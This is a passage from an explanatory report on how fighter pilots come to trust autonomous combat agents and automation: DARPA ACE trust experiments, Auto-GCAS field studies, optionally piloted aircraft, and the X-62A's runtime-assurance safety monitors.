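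Only nine pilots took part. If each flew all nine vignettes, there were 81 fights, but fights by the same pilot resemble each other because some people glance around more than others, whatever they think of the agent. If stable differences between pilots accounted for half of the variation in glancing, the 81 fights would provide about as much information about pilots in general as 16 fights by 16 different people. Comparisons between vignettes flown by the same pilot are much less affected. According to DARPA, the L-29 flights also used Air Force test pilots, who routinely work with equipment that may malfunction, so squadron pilots might watch the agent more or less than they did.

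Disengagement is the most obvious of the three indicators and probably the hardest to interpret. Developers of self-driving cars use miles per disengagement to measure how well their software drives, and Javorsek proposed hours per disengagement for aircraft. Highland and colleagues instead used disengagement as a sign of what the pilot thinks. A pilot may take over because the agent was failing, because the pilot wrongly believed it was, or partly for both reasons, so somebody has to judge each case before the count can be used to measure trust.

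A count of zero disengagements is also hard to interpret as a measure of trust. Test pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent during the X-62A's dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Yet Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, described the agents to The Air Current as "completely unproven robots" and credited the aircraft's automatic safety trips with protecting it, so he was relying on the aircraft rather than the agents.

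Highland and colleagues acknowledged that they had not established whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low, the main gap in their results. They left that question to later research. At best, they could tell that one pilot trusted the agent more than another did, or more in one vignette than in the next, but not which pilot was right.

### Workload and the shape of the fight

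Workload, the third indicator, is complicated because a dogfight is much more demanding at some moments than at others. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis supervised by Schnell, Thompson (2022) set out to identify the phases of air combat in which workload rises or falls while an autonomous pilot is in control. Thompson considered the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, as well as cockpit factors such as the number of tasks and the information displayed.

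Each of these can change how hard a pilot works and where they look without any change in trust. An invented example shows how badly this could mislead. A pilot looks at the fight 20% of the time when the opponent is far away and 60% of the time when it is close, whichever agent is flying. Agent A spends three quarters of its fights far from the opponent, and agent B spends one quarter.

| | Time far away | Time close | Overall share of looking at the fight |
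| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Agent B | 25% | 75% | 50% |

The pilot treats the two agents exactly alike at any given distance, although the last column makes it look as if the pilot trusts agent A much more. Averages over whole fights can't show this, so a useful trust measure has to compare moments with similar geometry and task load. Dividing the data from nine pilots this way leaves very little for each comparison.

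Thompson's question also has practical importance apart from trust. If workload peaks at close range, a pilot has little capacity left to run the battle at that moment, however good the agent is. ACE's division of labour would then work in some parts of a dogfight and fail in others.

### What it takes to identify overtrust

To say whether a pilot trusts an agent too much, researchers need to know how good the agent is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a SoarTech presentation, gives a test that uses three probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the agent will succeed at a task, P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and P_trust is the pilot's own estimate of P_auto. Following Okamura and Yamada, who published the scheme in 2020, Taylor defines

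$$\text{overtrust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}}, \qquad \text{undertrust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}.$$

Taylor's test defines overtrust more narrowly than the ordinary meaning, counting only errors that lead to a bad decision now. In the earlier example, the agent kept a safe distance in 70 of 100 passes on its own radar, and the pilot put the figure at 95. If that pilot would manage 85 by hand, the error counts as overtrust, because the pilot will leave the agent in control when taking over would be safer. If the pilot would manage only 60, the estimate is just as wrong, but it doesn't count as overtrust because leaving the agent in control is still the better choice. The same error could lead to a bad decision later if the agent gets worse or the pilot gets better.

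Eye tracking and heart rate can help estimate only P_trust. P_man is fairly easy to estimate by having pilots fly the same scenarios themselves. P_auto is harder because it takes many flights. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of fights of a certain kind, and researchers test it in nine of them, one with each of nine pilots. Their estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 26 percentage points either way, which is far too wide to show whether the agent is better or worse than the pilot. Even 81 such fights would leave a margin of about 9 points either way.

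Running the same fight ten thousand times in a simulator can make the margin of error on an agent's success rate tiny, but that rate only measures how well the agent does in the simulator. If the agent does worse in real flight, a pilot whose trust matches the rate on the cockpit display will trust the agent too much. Calibrating trust this way assumes that the agent's performance transfers to real flight, which the flights were meant to test.

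SoarTech had a similar problem when it built such a display. Taylor's team put three cues into a virtual-reality cockpit. The first showed whether the agent assessed its own position as offensive, neutral or defensive. The second showed an estimated chance of winning, such as 75% within the next 30 seconds, which was to come from an independent assessment of past performance in similar situations. The third warned of the direction and force of the next manoeuvre.

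Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The manoeuvre warning wasn't fully working when the pilots tried it. The estimate of winning was difficult to compute, and Taylor notes that it is useful only if it is reliable. The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, so the team had to slow the display so people could read it.

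Taylor adds that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the system less. ACE's stated aims include both calibrating and increasing trust. These aims are compatible only for pilots who start out trusting the agents too little, and nobody had established that the pilots did.

### The attention-calibration experiment

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, January 2026) reports an attempt to change pilots' behaviour as well as measure it. The DARPA contract that partly funded the paper has a 2022 number, so the flights may have taken place several years before publication.

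Smith and Schnell address how a pilot can watch the agent closely enough to notice when something goes wrong and still get other work done. In their experiment, participants flew live combat manoeuvres and worked on non-flying tasks directly related to the combat scenario. They did this with and without a new attention-calibration system, designed to help them divide their attention between the agent and the tasks. Smith and Schnell measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust.

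The abstract reports that overall task performance and trust increased with the system, while cognitive workload decreased. This is encouraging because the performance gain could easily have come from pilots working harder. It is decent evidence that a cockpit aid can make the pilot's job as manager easier, though the aid's value depends on the size of the gains.

If the agent flew equally well with and without the system, the rise in trust was an improvement only if the participants had trusted the agent too little to begin with. Pilots whose trust had been about right would have ended up overtrusting it. It's also unclear whether the participants came to trust the agent more or only the cues, since someone who expects a cue whenever the agent needs watching may reasonably feel safer without having more trust in the agent itself.

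An attention aid also interferes with gaze as a measure of trust, because a pilot's glance at the fight may reflect the aid's prompting as much as the pilot's doubts. Any study of such an aid needs a separate measure of trust that the aid doesn't directly affect.

### Who was flying the jet

Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* quotes Highland telling a DARPA conference that, once the agent is on and the fight begins, the pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm". That describes the fighter DARPA hoped to build. In the L-29 used in 2021, the evaluation pilot's safety depended on the person in the front seat.

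*Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement most explicitly. Six Test Pilot School students watched an "agent-directed human pilot" fight opponents of low, medium and high difficulty, and rated how appropriate the agent's behaviour was in each fight. The ratings varied with the opponent's difficulty, which suggests that the students judged each fight separately instead of giving the agent one overall mark. This is the kind of specificity that Lee and See describe. The students may also have been judging the outcome, since any agent's behaviour looks less appropriate when it is losing.

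The other works use a variety of wordings.

| Work | Who controlled the aircraft, in its own words | What it examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyons and colleagues | "agent-directed human pilot" | Ratings of the agent's behaviour |
| Highland and colleagues | "an autonomous agent controlling their own-ship" | Disengagement, cross-checks, workload, task performance |
| Thompson | "an autonomous pilot is in control" | Workload in different phases of combat |
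| Smith and Schnell | agents "simulated to be in control" | Gaze, head position, workload, task performance, trust |

Taken literally, Highland and colleagues and Thompson describe an agent that itself flew the aircraft. But a human probably moved the controls in their flights, because both worked with Schnell's laboratory in the period when The War Zone described a safety pilot making the inputs. Agents later got more direct access to these jets. In 2024, according to The War Zone, Lockheed Martin's agents sent commands straight to the L-29s' autopilots.

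In a Wizard of Oz study, a person plays the part of a machine. The design suits questions about the human participant because the evaluation pilot's eye and heart responses are real, as is the display. If the front-seat pilot flies the same way with and without a new cockpit aid, a difference in workload probably comes from the aid. The design also allowed the work to start in 2021, when nobody had cleared a learned agent to control a full-size jet in these tests.

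The design is much weaker for measuring trust in a learned agent, because the safety pilot in the front seat filters the agent's actions. A competent safety pilot won't fly a turn that would take the jet too close to the ground, even if the agent commands it. Heron's Falco sent about ten commands a second, far more than anyone could read and carry out, so a human relay would also smooth out any jerky or strange flying by such an agent. The evaluation pilots therefore saw few or none of the failures they would need to see to calibrate their trust in the agent. The reliability they learned to expect was that of an agent and a careful human working together.

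The relay also hides the gap between simulation and flight. If a policy has learned to exploit an error in its simulator, the flaw will show when its commands control a real aircraft directly, but a human pilot who follows those commands only roughly will correct for the difference without thinking.

Pilots' knowledge of the set-up also matters, because even a pilot who fully believed that the software was in charge would have known that someone with working controls was sitting in front. A better test would use an agent with a known flaw, such as recovering late from dives, and check whether pilots' trust falls in dives and stays the same elsewhere. Researchers could do much of that with a human relay if the safety pilot could imitate the flaw safely.

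### The Trust Capstone and the missing X-62A results

The next stage was supposed to remove the human relay. In late January 2023, less than two months after learned agents first flew the X-62A, the Test Pilot School hosted what DARPA called the ACE Trust Capstone, which used simulators "to gauge pilot-agent alignment". DARPA's announcement doesn't define the term, but it presumably means how far the agent does what the pilot would do or expect.

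Alignment in that sense is useful to know about, since a pilot who can anticipate the agent will be less likely to take over in alarm, but it is no substitute for reliability. Most F-16 pilots would have scored Falco's head-on attacks badly, even though those attacks won almost every fight, while an agent that had copied a pilot's bad habits would score well. The simulators also removed the physical danger that had been the reason for using the L-29.

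DARPA planned to follow the Capstone with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later in 2023. No public report of these flights or their results appears to exist. They may have taken place without being reported, or the programme may have changed its plans.

The X-62A did fly agents that year. DARPA (2024) describes demonstrations of autonomous combat manoeuvres in 2023 that continued into 2024. But having pilots aboard didn't make those flights a trust experiment. A safety pilot's job is to watch the agent, so constant watching isn't evidence of doubt, and a takeover may result from a test rule rather than from distrust. Measuring trust as the Iowa team did requires an evaluation pilot who has other work and is free to ignore the agent. The planned flights could have put such a pilot in a jet that a learned agent was actually flying.

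## What pilots' experience of other automation shows about calibrated trust

In the L-29 experiments, a human pilot probably carried out the agent's commands. F-16 pilots have much longer experience with software that takes control from them. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies it for a few seconds. NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system over nearly three decades, and the Air Force began installing it across the F-16 fleet in 2013, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Researchers could therefore track ordinary squadron pilots' trust in it for several years.

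The system is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented or have passed out under high g. Earlier systems only gave warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings weren't enough because some were false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to one, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly.

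### How the collision system decides to act

Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted trajectory with a profile of the terrain. When the two touch, the autopilot rolls the jet upright, pulls about 5 g until the jet is clear of the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

The difficulty is timing. Earlier designers had used height above the ground to decide when a recovery would come too early, but the height a jet needs depends heavily on how steeply it is diving. If speed V stays constant and the pull starts at once, a jet pulling n g out of a dive at angle γ loses a height of

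$$h = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right).$$

At 250 metres a second and 5 g, an aircraft needs about 210 metres of height to pull out of a 30-degree dive and about 750 metres to pull out of a 60-degree dive. A system that always acted at 750 metres would take over from a pilot in a 30-degree dive more than four seconds before it had to.

The developers used time instead. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their own comfort limit. They also rated their anxiety, which helped identify recoveries they had started earlier or later than they intended. The results define what the developers call a nuisance budget, the interval between the moment when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. An automatic recovery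 has to begin within that interval. Lyons and colleagues report that the acceptable time is the same for all aircraft, because the recovery already reflects what each aircraft can do.

The designers' aims, in order of priority, were to do no harm, to not impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose that one flight in 100,000 would crash into the ground without the system, and that the system activates wrongly on one flight in 10,000. Pilots would then experience ten unwanted activations for every crash it prevented, and many might switch it off.

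Pilots can also see an activation coming. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other on the head-up display as the jet gets closer to a recovery.

### From test pilots to squadrons

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability, the chevrons, and the recovery manoeuvre, the same wings-level pull they had been trained to fly. The system was designed to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this type, and the pilots had seen it work in tests. Some of the researchers came from organisations that had developed or tested the system, so they had a stake in the findings.

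Squadron pilots were less convinced at first. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots "did not really like" a system that took full control. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three yearly rounds of studies that he and his colleagues conducted with F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

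| Round | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | highly variable, "moderate at best" |
| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | moderate to high |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | very high among all pilots |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flights. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, still judged that pilots' trust in it that year was generally appropriate. They describe the pilots as healthily sceptical and inclined to blame faults on the hardware.

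The turning point came in the second year, with a video of the system saving a student pilot. By the third year, according to Lyons, the video was "kind of legendary", and another save, of a student and an instructor, had "sealed the deal". Training also helped. Instructors had pilots use a related function that flies the same kind of recovery on request, so even those who had never had an automatic activation knew what one would feel like.

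About two thirds of the pilots in the last round had never experienced an activation, so their very high trust must have come largely from videos, stories and training. A video of a save is good evidence that the system can work, but weak evidence of how often it does. Air University counts four pilots saved since 2014. A system that worked in only 70% of emergencies would still have about a 24% chance of succeeding in all four. The case for relying on Auto-GCAS therefore rests much more on the flight tests and the analysis of past accidents, although these are less memorable than a video.

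Unwanted activations didn't always reduce trust. In the second year, overall trust rose even though pilots were increasingly worried about a new cause of these activations. By the third year, they understood the cause, could predict when it would occur and respond to it, and knew that a fix was coming. The early errors had damaged trust more because pilots couldn't explain them. A fault probably reduces trust less when pilots know when it will and won't occur, as it should if their trust is calibrated.

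The rise in trust probably mostly corrected undertrust, since the system was already reliable when some units were flying with it off. But the three rounds don't show how much of the rise came from individual pilots trusting the system more. The samples shrank, their membership may have changed, and engineers were improving the system between rounds.

Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected the system to save them, and might use the chevrons to judge how low they could fly. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons when strafing (diving at a ground target to fire the gun). This may be a sensible use of an accurate cue. However, the 98% figure is based on accidents among pilots who flew without the system, so it could be too high if the system changes how pilots fly.

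### Two hundred hours with an optionally piloted aircraft

Auto-GCAS rarely acts, so it offers little evidence about how people come to trust software that flies continuously. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to an air combat agent. The Canadian company Ribbit had fitted a two-seat Challenger 2 light aircraft with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. Test crews collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023. Afterwards, two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data, then rated how much they had trusted the software on a scale from 0 to 1.

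They also rated a threshold, the amount of trust they needed in order to leave the software in control. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, a person takes over when the threshold rises above trust. Both can change during a flight:

- While taxiing, the threshold was very low because little could go wrong. A pilot sometimes took over anyway, out of impatience with the software's gentle acceleration and braking.
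- During take-off, the threshold rose with speed, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off caused distrust even when it was safe.
- In cruise, trust grew slowly to a higher level. The software held its path more precisely than the pilot did and gave a smoother ride.
- During landing, the threshold rose fastest and reached its highest point, then fell again once the aircraft was off the runway.

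Experience therefore increased trust most clearly in the phase where the software had time to show steady, good performance, but it did not make the crews equally relaxed about every task. For some tests, the aircraft had to oscillate at increasing frequencies so that engineers could measure its response. Pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software had finer control. The same motion may be easier to tolerate when a pilot is moving the stick and knows what the aircraft is about to do.

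The ratings can't test whether trust predicts takeovers, because the crews inferred how much they had trusted the software from the record of takeovers and their own body language. Unless someone measures the threshold independently, any takeover will also fit the model, since either a fall in trust or a rise in the threshold could explain it. Five of the seven researchers worked for Ribbit, and the crews had tested its product. The hand over the switch is better evidence than the trust scores, because the cockpit camera recorded it at the time.

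### Whether stated trust predicts use

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* analyzed survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they thought Auto-GCAS was and how much they reported using it. However, people who approve of a system may overstate how often they use it.

US Army researchers directly recorded aviators' use of automation in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). Seventeen Army aviators, with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours, did four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and the computer prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five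 minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable. They answered a questionnaire about their general trust in automation before the trials and another about their trust in this automation after each one.

Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they turned it on themselves or whether they followed the prompts. The task mattered much more. Aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

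The aviators used the 70% automation about as much as the 90% version. This may have been sensible, although it looks like poor calibration. Taylor's test is whether the automation does better than the person would by hand. Someone doing four tasks at once may do worse than 70% on some of them, and would then be right to hand those over at either level of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. Using automation more improved their scores by about one point for every extra 10% of the time, but it didn't make the work feel easier, possibly because they kept checking on it.

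The Army study found no link between trust and use, but with only 17 people it could have missed one. In a sample that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), another simulator study, found a correlation of 0.48. A sample like the Army's would miss a relationship that strong about half the time.

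Scielzo and Lin, of the training company CAE USA, put 14 military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator, where they directed four drones against air defences. Participants received recommendations, based on the drones' combined sensor readings, about which radar signals came from real targets and which from decoys. The experimenters made some of these recommendations wrong. Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.48 with the share of recommendations that participants followed. Trust ratings during the missions, on a scale from 1 to 5, had no significant relationship with following the recommendations.

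Even the 0.48 doesn't show that trust caused people to follow the advice. Participants learned after each decision whether it had been right, so good recommendations could have raised both their trust and their willingness to follow later ones. A stricter test would compare people who received equally good advice but trusted it to different degrees.

Scielzo and Lin also report that recommendations early in a mission set the level of trust, and that later changes in accuracy hardly altered it. This would matter for flight tests that begin with easy test points. But their text and design table are inconsistent about which missions began with good recommendations, so the result needs repeating.

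These studies support using questionnaires, as the Auto-GCAS researchers did, to find out what pilots think of a system and why. But they don't support using a high score to predict that pilots will leave an agent in control, particularly when workload or the task changes.

### One unreliable drone among four

If a pilot works with several agents and one of them makes mistakes, distrust could spread to the others. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect and had already observed it in laboratories. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Lyons and four colleagues looked for the effect among 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired.

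In a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot supervised four drones in each of six scenarios. They had to watch for errors, report unusual behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable. The pilots reported a higher workload with the unreliable drones, but their trust in the reliable ones didn't drop significantly. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no apparent difference.

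This is some evidence that experienced pilots can judge each machine separately, which Lee and See call specificity. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study. The task also made it easier to judge the drones separately, because it required pilots to look for errors in each one.

Whether pilots *should* trust each drone separately depends on why one fails. A broken sensor on one drone is little reason to distrust the other three. But if all four run the same neural network and one turns dangerously towards a friendly aircraft, the others may well do the same in that position, so pilots should distrust all four, at least for that kind of manoeuvre. The F-16 pilots' habit of blaming hardware for Auto-GCAS faults would therefore be a poor one to carry over to a learned agent, whose flaws are copied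 into every aircraft that uses it.

### From a fixed rule to a learned agent

Auto-GCAS is the best evidence that fighter pilots can come to accept software that takes the controls. It is weaker evidence on whether they would be right to trust a learned agent. An unconscious pilot has no chance of pulling up (in Taylor's terms, P_man is close to zero), so even a mediocre collision-avoidance system is better than none at the moment it acts. In a dogfight, the pilot is awake and trained to fight, so an agent must be much more reliable than that before it is safer to leave it in control.

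Pilots can also learn Auto-GCAS's one rule and one manoeuvre, and the chevrons show them when the rule is about to apply. A learned agent has no comparable rule, and SoarTech's manoeuvre warning, which would have served the same purpose as the chevrons, was still unfinished. Pilots would also find it harder to become familiar with a learned agent. Auto-GCAS makes the recovery that pilots would make themselves, while Falco won with head-on attacks that pilots' training rules forbid.

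A learned agent has the advantage of acting throughout a flight, so a pilot can see more of its behaviour in an afternoon than most F-16 pilots saw of Auto-GCAS in three years. The light-aircraft crews gained trust this way during cruise but remained wary during take-off and landing. A pilot who has watched an agent fly well at long range may have just as much reason to be wary of its first close pass.

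That experience can also go out of date. If an agent completes 60 close passes without a failure, evaluators can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of such passes. But if developers then retrain it, those results apply to the old network. Engineers changed Auto-GCAS and the light aircraft's software too, but with a fixed rule they can work out which situations a change affects. The effects of retraining are harder to predict. For example, Lockheed Martin's developers gave aircraft extra health in training, which had the side effect of making their agent break off attacks early. After retraining, evaluators would need to repeat at least some of the close passes, and pilots would need to know that the agent they trusted had changed.

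## The first flights of learned agents on a fighter, 2021–2022

Learned agents first flew a real fighter in December 2022, a little over two years after Falco beat Banger, and their developers were still changing them between flights. By comparison, engineers needed nearly three decades to develop Auto-GCAS, which has one rule and one manoeuvre.

In November 2020, Boeing, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and PhysicsAI won contracts to develop ACE's agents, according to DARPA (2020). The new agents had to fight in teams, first two against one and later two against two. In February 2021 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) held a first practice contest, in which two friendly F-16s worked together against one enemy. APL reports that the agents now had a missile for distant targets as well as a gun. They also had to hold their fire when a friendly aircraft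 might be in the way, which Javorsek considered essential if one of those aircraft was going to have a person in it.

This removed some of the simplifications of the AlphaDogfight Trials, but the fights still took place in a simulator. According to The War Zone, Javorsek said that earlier attempts to move agents into the real world had been "brittle" because some relied too much on "digital artifacts from the simulation environment". Making the simulated fight more complicated doesn't solve this, because an agent that benefits from an error in the simulated aerodynamics can still benefit from it after a teammate and a missile are added.

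### The planned path through small aircraft

The briefing slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021) laid out DARPA's path through increasingly realistic aircraft, from simulation through commercial drones to the L-39 jet trainer and the F-16D. Javorsek described the purpose as maintaining "the custody of trust".

| Stage | Plan in 2020–2021 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
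| Simulation | Team fights with guns and missiles | APL held the first in February 2021 |
| Small uncrewed aircraft | Live dogfights with propeller and jet drones in late 2021 | DARPA skipped this phase |
| Full-size jets | Live dogfights from 2023, with a safety pilot aboard an L-39 | Agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16D, against simulated opponents in December 2022 |

An early schedule published in Janes planned one-against-one fights between real jets for the first quarter of 2023. By April 2021, APL expected them in late 2023 and 2024. The December 2022 flights took place before both dates, partly because they used only one jet.

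Some small aircraft probably flew. In 2021, Johns Hopkins APL was putting agents onto its own small aircraft to reduce the risk of the later flights, and *AI-Piloted Aviation* lists "live subscale aircraft" among APL's contributions to ACE. *AI-Piloted Aviation* describes no dogfights between these aircraft and no results.

A bad agent could have crashed a small drone at little cost and with nobody aboard. Flying one would also have exposed the software to real delays, wind and imperfect measurements of the aircraft's own motion. But a drone doesn't respond to commands as an F-16 does, and the *BVR Sim* experiment suggests how badly an agent can do when the response to its commands changes. Developers would have had to adapt or retrain each agent for the drone and again for the fighter. The missing drone stage would therefore have been a good test of the developers' methods but a poor test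 of the agents that later flew the X-62A.

The agents still went through stages of testing on the ground. Search describes a build-up from software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the agent's actual code flies a simulated aircraft, to hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the code also runs on the aircraft's computing hardware. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation can catch problems like the one Lockheed Martin's team found in 2020, when a different graphics processor changed who won.

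Developers also had performance targets. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company, which had by then bought Falco's developer, Heron Systems, required its agent to win more than 90% of its offensive fights and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones before it was ready for live flight. But a 90% win rate in a simulator has the same weakness as Falco's 5–0 win.

### An aircraft built for bad flight controls

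Test pilots trained on the X-62A long before it carried a neural network. It first flew in 1992 as the NF-16D VISTA, an F-16 that could imitate other aircraft. Casem (2021), in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*, quotes Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that almost a thousand students and staff had used it to practise testing aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities".

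The VISTA NF-16D has two flight control systems. Bailey and Landers (1998), in *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development*, explain that the second, the Variable Stability System (VSS), runs in parallel with the F-16's normal controls. Pilots engage it only in the air, where it commands the tail, ailerons, rudder, flaps and thrust with almost full authority. The front-seat pilot flies through this experimental system, while the safety pilot in the back can take over at any time. Bailey and Landers concluded that this arrangement let engineers test experimental controls safely without extensively verifying the software, and the first learned agent used it 24 years later.

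In the 2021–2022 upgrade, Calspan supplied a new version of the VSS. *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (Lockheed Martin, 2023) lists two additions by Lockheed Martin: software that makes the jet respond like a chosen model aircraft, and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which connects an agent to the controls. The Air Force had first wanted SACS for Skyborg, a programme on drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The jet first flew with the new VSS on 20 September 2022, and Calspan expected to finish integrating SACS in November. When the agents flew in December, they and the equipment connecting them to the jet were new, but engineers had left the old safety trips unchanged.

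### From the agent's command to the control surfaces

The most detailed public account of the command path comes from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, who connected their own software to the X-62A in September 2024. The agents of 2022 may have used somewhat different commands, but with that reservation the sequence is as follows:

1. SACS sends the agent the jet's own state, such as its speed, attitude and height. Data about the opponent comes from elsewhere, in December 2022 from a simulation.
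2. The agent chooses a load factor, which is the number of g the jet should pull, and a roll rate.
3. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose should rise. It passes the roll rate on unchanged.
4. Lower layers of conventional control software work out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.
5. The safety trips check the jet against more than 200 limits. If it gets too close to one, they disconnect the experimental system, steady the aircraft and give control to the safety pilot.
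6. The safety pilot watches throughout and can disconnect the agent without waiting for a trip.

The conversion in step 3 is simple when the wings are level. In the model that Singletary and colleagues use, a jet with speed V, nose angle θ and load factor n pitches up at

$$\dot\theta = \frac{g}{V}\,(n - \cos\theta).$$

A command for 4 g in level flight becomes a pitch rate of about 6.7 degrees a second at 250 metres a second, and 8.4 degrees a second at 200. Conventional software works out how much elevator is needed at each speed, so the agent never has to learn this. Errors in the training simulator's model of the elevator then matter less, provided the jet reaches the commanded g about as quickly as the simulator did.

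The X-62A's software for imitating other aircraft may have narrowed the simulation gap further. According to AFRL, the X-62A, itself an F-16, was imitating an F-16 during these tests, which means that the control software was correcting the real jet towards the behaviour of a modelled one. If the agents had trained on a similar model, the X-62A would have behaved more like their simulation than a standard F-16 would. Good transfer to the X-62A would then be weaker evidence of good transfer to VENOM's ordinary F-16s.

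The limits concern the jet's own condition. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes what the system may monitor, such as how far and how fast the control surfaces move, the angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factor and roll rate. Together these limits confine experiments to a smaller range of conditions than an F-16 can fly in, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. Gray told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because for a moment things still seem to be going wrong before they "slowly get better".

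### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. A simple monitor that they can check thoroughly watches a controller too complex to check that way, and overrides it when necessary. Hobbs and colleagues favor this approach because traditional verification of an autonomous control system might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, which is infeasible. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how designers can build the monitor separately from the main controller, so that one team can concentrate on performance and another on safety. They also don't need a new monitor each time they retrain the network.

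The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Let h(x) be the margin between the aircraft's state x and the limit, such as its height above a minimum altitude. A positive margin now is not enough, since a jet in a steep dive may be above the minimum and already unable to stay there. One solution is to predict what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began immediately. Singletary and colleagues use the smallest margin along that predicted path:

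$$h_I(x) = \min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(t, x)\big),$$

where φ_b(t, x) is the state after t seconds of the backup manoeuvre. (Their full version also requires the manoeuvre to end somewhere the aircraft can remain safe.) The monitor must step in before h_I drops below zero.

For example, suppose the minimum altitude is 3,000 metres and a jet is diving at 250 metres a second. The backup is a 5 g pull-up that starts after a one-second delay. In a 30-degree dive, the jet loses 125 metres during the delay and about 210 in the pull-up, so the monitor has to act by 3,335 metres. In a 60-degree dive, it has to act by about 3,970 metres. Neither figure depends on why the agent was diving or on anything inside its network.

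A switching monitor takes control completely and starts the backup. A filtering monitor changes the command only as much as it needs to. Singletary and colleagues built a version that blends the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\, h_I)}.$$

λ sets how much control passes from the pilot to the backup, a level 180-degree turn. It is close to 0 far from a limit, so the pilot's command goes through almost unchanged, and it reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The constant β determines how early the blending begins. In a dogfight, blending has an advantage over switching because a brief intervention needn't end the fight.

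The team tested the monitor on the X-62A at 14 test points during five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the jet and was told to try to break the limits. The blended controls kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet when the pilot tried to climb and dive out of that band. In a test with a 4 g limit, the pilot pulled hard and the measured load factor exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. In the researchers' simplified model, the load factor never overshoots the command, so capping the command guarantees that the jet stays within the limit. The overshoot was harmless, but it showed that the monitor had a small simulation gap of its own, so engineers need to set its limits with some margin.

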